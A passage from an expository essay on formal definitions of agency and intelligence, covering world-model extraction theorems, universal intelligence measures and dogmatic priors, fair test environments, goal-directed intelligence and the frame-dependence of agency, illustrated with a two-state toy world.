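Lu and colleagues try to identify which transitions a system models accurately. Someone unlocking a door, for example, needs to know how keys work but can be wrong about most of the building. Their method uses bets about one transition at a time to derive the range of probabilities consistent with the system's choices at a given failure rate. If the true probability lies within that range, they certify the transition. They prove a tighter bound for certified transitions, which in their experiments was 0.0067 at a depth of 100, compared with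 0.0531 from the original theorem.

The method needs the true probability, or a good estimate of it, to decide what to certify, so the certified estimates are accurate partly because the method discards those that don't match the truth. It can still help check a system in a simulator. In a maze with 625 cells, Lu and colleagues placed a key and a door at certified transitions, and their agent fetched the key and reached the door by nearly the shortest route. When they placed a pen and paper at uncertified transitions instead, the agent often got stuck in loops. This agent, too, planned its routes with an explicit model.

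### Policies that toss coins

If a system chooses at random, its actions may not reveal all the information it contains. Suppose it tosses a coin to decide its first action and then does whatever the bet requires. One of the two results must happen, so it wins exactly half the time whatever p is. Its failure rate is therefore at most 1/2, although its choices contain no information about p.

Cifuentes proves that below this limit the model is still recoverable. The method finds the largest k at which the system gives "more than k" at least as much probability as "at most k". With N attempts, the error is at most

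√(2p(1 − p)L/N) + 2L/(3N) + 1/N, where L = ln[2(1 − δ)/(1 − 2δ)]

As δ approaches 1/2, L grows without limit and the bound becomes useless. For p = 0.5, δ = 0.25 and 100 attempts, the bound is about 0.091, compared with 0.058 for a deterministic policy.

### Hidden states

The original theorem assumes that the system sees the whole state. Cifuentes also removes this assumption and proves that the same bound applies in partially observable environments. We can recover the probability of each transition between hidden states, given the action. Surprisingly, this holds even if every state looks the same and the system never knows where it is.

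This is because the goals still refer to the true states, so a blind system can have the goal of making "go" work at B at least eight times in ten attempts. It can pursue this goal by placing its bet and then acting at random forever. It will eventually choose "go" at B ten times, and each attempt succeeds with probability p. The system may achieve its goal without ever finding out, but to bet well it has to know which result is more likely.

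Since acting at random doesn't use observations, these bets don't reveal how the hidden states produce observations. The result also depends on how we define success. If goals referred only to observations and every state looked the same, optimal behaviour would reveal nothing about the transitions. Cifuentes notes that a penalty for taking too long might make the theorem false, because wandering at random would no longer be the best way to complete the attempts.

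Nayebi takes the other approach and asks the system to bet on what it will observe. In the lift example, the two upper floors have identical corridors and moves sometimes fail. If a passenger presses "up" once from the lobby, sees a corridor and then presses "down", the probability of seeing the lobby next is 0.95. If the passenger instead presses "up" twice, seeing a corridor both times, before pressing "down", the probability is only about 0.05. A passenger who makes the same bet in both cases will do badly in one of them, so a successful passenger must remember something that distinguishes the two histories.

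Nayebi generalises this argument. To keep its average shortfall low on bets about observations, an agent needs a memory that separates histories whenever the odds differ enough to matter. This memory works like a belief state, at least for the predictions that the bets test. Its distinctions must match the real environment, whereas the beliefs in Biehl and Virgo's interpretation of a machine's states need not. But we can't recover the hidden transition probabilities from this memory, because different hidden mechanisms can produce the same observations.

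### New goals and altered worlds

The environment class in these theorems contains just one environment, and only the goals vary. *General agents contain world models* describes a related 2024 result by Richens and Everitt in which the environment varies instead. They proved that a system able to adapt to a large enough set of changes in its environment must have learned a causal model.

The difference matters when one part of a state affects another at the same moment. Suppose a building's state records whether there is a fire and whether an alarm is ringing. A table of transition probabilities, which gives the chance of each combination after each action, is enough to plan for any goal involving fires and alarms. The same table would usually fit whether fires set off alarms or alarms started fires. But to predict whether disconnecting the alarm will reduce fires, a system needs to know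 which causes which. Coping with altered worlds therefore requires more knowledge than coping with new goals. The adaptation test of Kenton and colleagues checks whether a system can cope with altered worlds.

A transition table contains some causal information, since it gives the effects of the system's own actions. But Nayebi points out that it generally doesn't determine what would have happened on a particular occasion if the system had acted differently. For example, two actions that each work half the time might always work on the same occasions or always on opposite ones. The table is the same in both cases, so a person who tried one action and failed can't use it to tell whether the other would have succeeded.

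### Environments that don't force a model

Suppose that "go" leads from B to A with probability p, but nothing leads back. Let the system start at B and announce its bet without acting. Once an attempt succeeds, the system can't make any more, so there are only two ways to complete ten attempts. It can fail every time, or it can fail nine times and then succeed. When k is 0, the choice is between

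(1 − p)¹⁰ and (1 − p)⁹p

so an optimal bet reveals only whether p is above 1/2. For larger k, "more than k" is impossible and the bet reveals nothing. Other goals can do better. A choice between succeeding at the first attempt and failing at the first seven, for example, shows whether p is above about 0.2.

If the system can't reach a state, goals that require it to act there are impossible. Every policy fails equally at those goals, so no behaviour reveals what would happen in that state. This is one reason for requiring a communicating environment. The requirement is awkward for living things, because an environment that contains death isn't communicating, yet *General agents contain world models* suggests that animals might have had to learn accurate models because the risk of death kept them from making repeated attempts.

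A system with only a few goals may also not need a model. If its only goal is to reach A eventually, trying "go" until it works succeeds with probability 1, whether p is 0.8 or 0.01. The system needs to know p only if its best action depends on p. A deadline or an alternative to bet on would make p relevant.

Requiring success in many environments raises a different problem, because the system doesn't know at first which one it is in. Suppose p is 0.8 in one environment and 0.2 in another, and the system must bet at its first step on whether "go" will work more than five times in ten. Either bet will fail more than 96% of the time in one of the two environments, and choosing by coin toss will fail about half the time in both. The theorem therefore applies to a system that has already learned about its environment, or whose designers have built that knowledge in. A universal learner of the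 kind Legg and Hutter describe would first need time to experiment, and an observer could extract a model only from its later bets.

### Look-up tables and models that nothing uses

A look-up table can also satisfy the theorem. The two-state world has four transitions from one state to the other, counting each action separately. With ten attempts per bet, a table of 40 first actions would be enough to recover all four probabilities to within 0.1. A system that looks up its bets in this table doesn't predict anything or compare possible futures, though whoever filled in the table may have. Alternatively, an evolutionary process may have discarded every table with worse entries.

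The table contains a model in the sense that its entries determine the probabilities. *General agents contain world models* states that the theorem establishes only this, not that the system uses the model to plan. Dovetail's limit on the length of a policy's description would help by ruling out long tables. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 combinations of state, action and next state, so a table for bets with 100 attempts would need about 200,000 entries. A program that stored the 2,000 probabilities and calculated its bets from them could be much shorter.

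Stored responses are enough when new situations closely resemble old ones. A courier who has memorised routes to a hundred addresses can deliver to the house next door to one of them. But if any of 20 roads might be closed on a given day, there are more than a million combinations of open and closed roads, and closing a single bridge can change the whole route. A courier who can handle all of these combinations almost certainly works out routes from knowledge of the roads. This argument is less precise than the theorem, but unlike the theorem, it gives a reason to expect that the courier uses that knowledge.

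Looking inside a system provides more direct evidence. Researchers can find a pattern of activity in a neural network that seems to represent the state of the world, change it, and check whether the network acts as if the world had changed. If it does, the pattern probably affects its decisions. *General agents contain world models* warns against treating this as independent proof of a world model. Expecting the network to respond sensibly to such changes means assuming that it can adapt to altered worlds, an ability that already requires a causal model, by the 2024 theorem.

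A system can also have a good model and fail the test because it plans badly. If we assume that its choices are nearly optimal given what it believes, the same extraction method recovers the system's own model, accurate or not. But this result depends heavily on the assumption. Lu and colleagues prove that when a policy falls short on every goal in a set, one can construct a false model of the environment in which the same policy performs well on all of them. A system that keeps betting on "more than 8" when p is 0.5 might believe that "go" nearly always works, or it might know the true probability and miscalculate the odds. Measuring p shows that the bet is a mistake, but not whether a false belief or a miscalculation caused it.

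## Is there a choice of environment class that is not arbitrary?

Everitt and colleagues would score stay/go at 1, but at −1 if an experimenter swapped the effects of its two actions. If verdicts depend this much on the environment, whoever chooses the environments strongly influences what counts as an agent. Several researchers have looked for a class of environments that can be chosen on general principles rather than by personal preference.

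### Every computable environment

One proposal, Legg and Hutter's measure of universal intelligence, includes every computable environment and gives simpler ones more weight. *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007) argues that this measure is not centred on humans, because its definition uses only fundamental concepts such as computation and complexity.

But the weights depend on the programming language, or formally, on the choice of universal Turing machine (an idealised computer that can run any program). Switching machines changes the length of each environment's shortest program by at most a constant, roughly the length of a program that translates between the two machines. This is reassuring for pure prediction, because a system that uses these weights to predict a computable sequence of bits makes a limited number of mistakes, and switching machines changes that limit only by a constant.

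Leike and Hutter (2015) show in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that systems that act have no such guarantee. For example, suppose that in the two-state world A gives a reward of 1 per step, B gives nothing, gamma is 0.9, and the system starts at A. The system considers two hypotheses. The first is that it is in the ordinary two-state world. The second is that everything works as usual until it first departs from go/go, which ends all rewards forever.

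Following go/go is worth 5.26 under both hypotheses. Staying at A is worth 10 in the ordinary world but only 1 if the threat is real. If the threat has probability w, staying is worth 10 − 9w on average, so the system should follow go/go when w is above about 0.53. It will never discover that the threat is empty, because both hypotheses predict the same observations while it follows go/go.

Leike and Hutter do the same for any computable policy π. Let ξ be the weighted average of all the environments in the class. They define an environment ν that behaves like ξ until the system does something π would not do, and then gives a reward of 0 forever. Their new weighting is

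ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ

where ε is a small positive number. Every environment still has some weight, so ξ′ is as universal as ξ. Leike and Hutter call it a dogmatic prior. While the system follows π, the probability of ν stays at 1/(1 + ε). If values range from 0 to 1, any departure from π is therefore worth less than ε. AIXI, the theoretical agent that maximises expected reward under such a weighting, will follow π as long as it expects π to earn more than ε.

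The theorem about scores applies to any computable policy π, including the policy of doing nothing. For any ε above 0, some universal weighting puts π's discounted score within ε of the highest score that any policy can get. π's score may still be far from 1, since the highest attainable score may be low. A related result is that however we build AIXI, some other weighting gives it a score of at most ε and gives a rival policy a score of at least 1 − ε. The environment with most of the weight gives a reward of 0 forever after AIXI's first action and 1 forever after any other first action.

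A bad weighting can also make AIXI do badly at ordinary tasks. Suppose a system earns a reward of 1 for each bit it predicts correctly, and the policy π gets every third bit right. AIXI with a dogmatic prior for π then averages 1/3 per bit, while random guessing averages 1/2.

If the system has a fixed lifetime, some weightings make every policy equally good. For example, Leike and Hutter construct a machine on which every program begins with random bits that scramble the effects of the actions. In the two-state world, this is like tossing a coin before each step to decide whether to swap "stay" and "go". *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds a "Gödel prior" that stops a computable version of AIXI from acting at all.

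We can't avoid the problem by dropping the weights. Without them, we could say one policy beats another if it does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. But Leike and Hutter prove that no policy beats another in this sense when the class contains every computable environment. Wherever two policies first choose differently, some environment gives a reward of 1 forever for one choice and 0 forever for the other.

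Leike and Hutter acknowledge that these machines are contrived, but it is hard to say what makes a machine natural. One test is whether short programs can translate between it and a standard machine in both directions. With ε at 0.01, the dogmatic machine needs at most seven extra bits to run programs written for the original. Translation the other way requires a description of π, which is also short if π is "do nothing". So this test doesn't exclude dogmatic machines for simple policies, and it requires someone to choose the standard machine. Markus Müller tried in 2010 to avoid that choice by weighting machines according to how easily they simulate each other, but no stable set of weights exists.

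Another reply is that AIXI explores too little. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) suggests Thompson sampling, in which a system picks a hypothesis at random according to its probability and acts for a while as if it were true. A system that followed go/go because it expected a bad outcome otherwise would then sometimes try staying at A. But exploration can be dangerous, and although it improves the system, it doesn't tell us which weights to use when we score the system's behaviour.

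In some smaller classes, the dogmatic prior does not prevent learning. A system that maximises expected reward learns to act optimally in an MDP if no mistake is permanent and the system's horizon keeps growing. This suggests restricting the class instead of including every environment.

### Fair tests

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, want a test that gives reliable results from a small sample of environments and a limited number of steps, so they require environments to discriminate between systems, react immediately and be balanced. In a balanced environment, rewards lie between −1 and 1, and a system acting at random has an expected total reward of 0. The two-state world is balanced if A gives 1, B gives −1 and both starting states are equally likely.

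*An architecture for the evaluation of intelligent systems* (2011) makes the first requirement precise. At any point, there must be at least two ways of acting over the next n steps that lead to different total rewards. A world where "stay" and "go" have the same effect fails this test, and so does the permanent punishment in a dogmatic prior.

However, the definition allows environments where a system can fall into a "hole", as long as rewards vary inside it. If one action in the hole earns a thousandth more reward than another, the environment still meets the definition, and the threat of falling in is almost as strong as before. We can also balance the environment by adjusting the size of the punishment. These requirements remove environments that would waste a tester's time, but they don't stop someone from choosing environments that favour a particular policy.

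Alexander and Hutter (2021), in *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence*, impose a stricter kind of fairness. They allow negative rewards and pair each environment with a "dual", which is identical except that every reward has the opposite sign. They require each environment to have the same complexity as its dual, and so the same weight. We can give a standard universal machine this property by making every program begin with a keyword, POS or NEG, that determines whether the rewards change sign.

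The table applies this to the two-state world, with gamma at 0.9 and a system that starts at A. "Flee the reward" moves after a positive reward and stays after a negative one.

| Policy | A pays 1, B pays −1 | Dual | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| stay/go | 10 | −10 | 0 |
| go/go | 0.53 | −0.53 | 0 |
| follow the reward | 10 | 8 | 9 |
| flee the reward | −8 | −10 | −9 |

A policy that ignores rewards acts identically in an environment and its dual, so its gains in one cancel its losses in the other. Alexander and Hutter prove that every such policy has a universal intelligence of 0, so a policy that does nothing can no longer rank near the top. They also show that reversing a policy's responses to rewards reverses the sign of its score.

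A negative score may still reflect ability, just as someone who gets every answer wrong in a true-or-false test must know as much as someone who gets every answer right. Alexander and Hutter therefore accept two measures as valid: the score, which measures performance, and its absolute value, which measures the ability to push rewards consistently in one direction.

A symmetric weighting of environments can still be biased. Suppose a policy always chooses "go" if its first reward is positive and always chooses "stay" if it is negative. One environment begins with a small positive reward, then rewards every "go" until the first "stay", and gives no reward after that. In its dual, the first reward is negative and each "go" brings a penalty until the first "stay". The policy is optimal in both. If a symmetric weighting puts nearly all its weight on this pair, the policy gets almost the highest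 possible score despite learning nothing after its first reward.

### Environments that simulate the system

Including every environment also requires deciding what counts as one. The environments discussed so far respond only to what a system does. *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning* (Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues, 2021) also allows them to respond to what the system would do in other circumstances. Such an extended environment can simulate the system and use the result to decide the system's reward. It responds only to the system's policy, so it treats two programs with the same policy alike.

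In one example, a room contains a button a quarter of the time. Pushing the button earns 1, and leaving it alone costs 1. When there is no button, the environment works out whether the system would have pushed one. If so, the system loses 1, and otherwise it gains 1. A system that pushes every button averages

0.25 × 1 − 0.75 × 1 = −0.5

while one that never pushes averages 0.5. Four standard learning algorithms averaged between −0.24 and −0.50 over 100,000 steps. Whenever a button is present, pushing it brings an immediate gain and no later cost, so it is hard for a learner to find out that its willingness to push is the cause of its losses in the other rooms.

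Extended environments can express some preferences that ordinary rewards can't, such as Alice's preference for stay/go over stay/stay when Bob always starts at A. An extended environment can reward Bob for what he would do at B without ever sending him there.

Alexander and colleagues show that extended environments can even distinguish between policies that no ordinary environment could tell apart. Suppose one policy always takes action a, and another does the same except that it would take action b after a history in which it had already taken b. Neither policy ever takes b, so that history can never occur, but an extended environment can still reward one policy and not the other.

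Alexander and colleagues propose averaging over all extended environments, again with more weight on simple ones, to measure how well a system takes its own hypothetical behaviour into account. Including these environments changes what the score measures. Legg and Hutter's aim of making their class as large as possible seems to favour including them, but we can't use breadth to decide which ability to measure. A company can run copies of a program in simulated situations before deciding whether to use it, so the extended class is realistic for that program, but nobody can do the same with a mouse.

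### Goals that are simple but hard to achieve

Instead of fixing the environments, a definition could allow any environment and any goal but charge for complicated ones. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of agents, takes this approach. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), she makes two objections to Legg and Hutter's measure. Its dependence on the universal machine has no useful limit, and its use of a reward signal is itself a restrictive choice of utility function. Her own measure of a policy π, which she calls goal-directed intelligence, is

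g(π) = max over U and ζ of [C(π′) − C(U) − D(ζ₀‖ζ)]

The terms have the following meanings:

- U is the goal that the observer attributes to the system, in the form of a utility function over histories.
- ζ is the system's supposed beliefs about its environment.
- C is a cost in bits, which combines the length of a program with charges for the computing time and memory it uses.
- π′ is the cheapest policy that achieves at least as much expected utility as π, given U and ζ.
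- ζ₀ is a standard set of beliefs that gives simpler environments more weight.
- D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far ζ departs from ζ₀.

A policy scores highly if its goal is easy to describe but hard to achieve. For example, the rules and aim of chess fit in a page or two, but a program that plays well in a reasonable time is likely to need a much longer description. The utility function that makes a twitching creature optimal doesn't raise its score, because the function takes about as long to describe as the twitching. No policy can score more than the length of its own description, since the policy itself is always among those that do equally well. The four simple policies in the two-state world therefore all score close to zero.

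Switching universal machines changes the score by at most a constant. This improves on Legg and Hutter's measure, although the constant could be large enough to make small scores meaningless.

However, the penalty on beliefs is too weak to exclude the dogmatic prior. Suppose a policy is a list of 1,000 coin tosses, with "stay" for heads and "go" for tails. The observer says that the system wants a certain signal at step 1,001, and that it puts half of its probability on the signal coming only if the system follows this list exactly, and the other half on the standard beliefs. The divergence D is then at most one bit, because the standard beliefs keep half of their weight.

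Performing the list produces the signal with probability at least 1/2, and any other sequence does worse. Every policy that does as well must therefore contain the list, which normally takes about 1,000 bits to describe. The goal takes only a few bits, so a meaningless list of coin tosses gets a score close to 1,000. We can close this loophole by counting a full description of the beliefs against the score. That description is about as long as the description of the list, so the score would fall to around zero.

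### Does simplicity separate goals from biases?

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, doubt that an observer can find a system's goal by looking for the simplest explanation of its behaviour. They split an explanation into a reward function and a planner, a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of a person's biases and mistakes. For any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy, so if we know nothing about the planner, we can't infer anything about the reward from behaviour.

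Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the true pair of planner and reward is no simpler than the others. They describe three degenerate pairs that take only a few extra lines of code to construct from a policy, so these pairs are close to the shortest possible explanations. They also show that reversing the sign of the reward and making the planner minimise instead of maximise leaves the behaviour unchanged and the description hardly longer. For example, describing someone as wanting to be rich and planning well is about as simple as describing them as wanting to be poor and planning as badly as possible.

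They argue less formally that a realistic account of human goals is much more complicated. It would have to specify, for instance, how much an irrelevant number affects what someone will pay for chocolate and for wine. It would also have to settle questions on which people disagree with each other, and sometimes with their own earlier answers. Their proofs assume a "reasonable" programming language, because an artificial one could make the true explanation as short as we like.

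*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* rejects the conclusion that we can't infer a goal from behaviour alone. We can test whether the argument applies to Kosoy's measure by using the four constructions on a strong chess player, with the full penalty for beliefs.

| Planner | Reward | Why the score is low |
|---|---|---|
| ignores the reward and makes these moves anyway | always 0 | the cheapest policy does just as well |
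| maximises the immediate reward | 1 for each move the player would make | the reward costs as much to describe as the policy |
| minimises the immediate reward | −1 for each move the player would make | a policy of other moves does better |
| plans as badly as possible | 1 for losing | a careless player does better |

None of these explanations gets a high score under Kosoy's measure, so the formal argument doesn't apply to it. Armstrong and Mindermann consider an observer who wants the shortest description of the planner and reward together. Kosoy doesn't let the observer choose the planner. Her measure always scores a policy by the expected utility it achieves, and it gives higher scores to explanations in which a simple goal accounts for complex behaviour.

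But Armstrong and Mindermann also conclude that any method needs an assumption about rationality that doesn't come from observation. This does apply to her measure, which assumes that systems tend to achieve what they want. It can't represent biases separately from goals and capability. If temptation leads Alice to the doughnut shop on her way to the vegetarian café, the measure must either include doughnuts in Alice's goal or treat her as less capable of reaching the café.

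A high score also might not identify a single goal. Kosoy conjectured that when a policy scores highly enough under two goals, whatever is best for one is nearly best for the other. She later said she thought her formal statement of this was false, though another version might work.

### Agency relative to a frame

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* accepts that agency is relative and argues that this is unavoidable. It starts from four conditions, due largely to the philosopher Xabier Barandiaran and colleagues. An agent has a boundary that separates it from its surroundings, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts what it does in pursuit of that goal. The paper argues that we can't check any of these without making a choice first, and it calls the four choices together a reference frame. A thermostat illustrates each of them:

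- **Boundary:** We can draw it around the sensor and switch alone, or include the heater. In the first case the output is an electrical signal, and in the second it is heat.
- **Source of action:** In a model that contains only the room temperature and the switch, the room seems to push the thermostat around. In a model that also contains the way its designers selected its rule, the thermostat may be part of an agent.
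- **Goal:** Even a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20°C fits the goal "set the temperature to 20°C". We need some principle to decide whether a goal like this is meaningful.
- **Adaptivity:** The thermostat's output changes with the temperature but its rule doesn't, so the verdict depends on which kind of change counts, as it did for follow-the-reward.

The paper also mentions Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick. The stick may be part of what the person acts and senses with, or an object in the hand, depending on the activity.

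These examples make a good case that we need a frame. The paper also makes the stronger claim that the choice of frame is arbitrary. The examples support this if "arbitrary" means that nothing in the system alone determines the choice, but not if it means that we never have a good reason to prefer one frame to another. For example, a train passenger's speed is zero relative to the carriage and 100 kilometres an hour relative to the track. We need the first figure to know whether she can pour a cup of tea, and the second to know when she will arrive.

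The paper's claims about source of action and adaptivity are also existence claims, meaning that for some systems, at least two frames lead to different conclusions. All plausible frames might still agree about other systems. One can define a frame in which a rock has the goal of rolling downhill, but no one has to take it as seriously as a frame in which attributing a goal must improve our predictions.

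Such reasons come from the observer's interests and not from the system, as a defender of the paper could point out, so agency isn't a property of the system alone. But a property can be relative without being arbitrary. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* suggests that predictive or explanatory power might be a principle for choosing frames, and leaves open which principles we can defend.

### Choosing the class by its purpose

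If the observer's question can justify the choice of a frame, it can also justify the choice of an environment class. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe note that environments in which actions affect rewards but not later observations test sequence prediction but not planning. Alexander and Hutter similarly treat dependence on the universal machine as a possible advantage, because someone who wants to measure intelligence at chess can choose a machine on which chess-related environments have the shortest programs.

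For an observer who wants to predict a system, the obvious class is the set of situations in which the system will operate, weighted by likelihood. This fits the approach of MacDermott and colleagues, who measure goal-directedness by how well a goal predicts a system's actions. Unlike the choice of a universal machine, this choice can be wrong. If an engineer assumes that a system will always start at A but it often starts at B, their predictions will fail.

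How much weight a situation gets may need to depend on its consequences as well as its likelihood. Suppose a system starts at A and somebody moves it to B in one run out of a hundred. An observer who can't tell whether the system's policy is to stay at A and leave B, or to stay at both, will still predict 99 per cent of the runs correctly. That is good enough for estimating where the system usually is. But if being stuck at B would cause a serious accident, the observer should give the rare case much more weight.

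Different observers will now reach different verdicts about the same system, but this is defensible because they are asking different questions and each can check the answer. A more practical problem is that we often don't know where a system will operate, since people may put it to new uses or its own actions may change its surroundings. An observer who is unsure of this has reason to use a broader class, including altered worlds like the one in which "stay" and "go" swap effects.

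No class of environments helps with every purpose, though. In Armstrong and Mindermann's setting, an observer who knows a person's policy completely still can't tell what the person wants. Trying new environments would rule out some explanations, such as that the person follows a fixed rule whatever its effects. But someone who wants A and plans well will always act the same as someone who wants B and plans as badly as possible, if B's rewards are the negatives of A's. The difference doesn't matter for predicting what the person will do, but an observer who wants to help has to assume something about how well the person plans.
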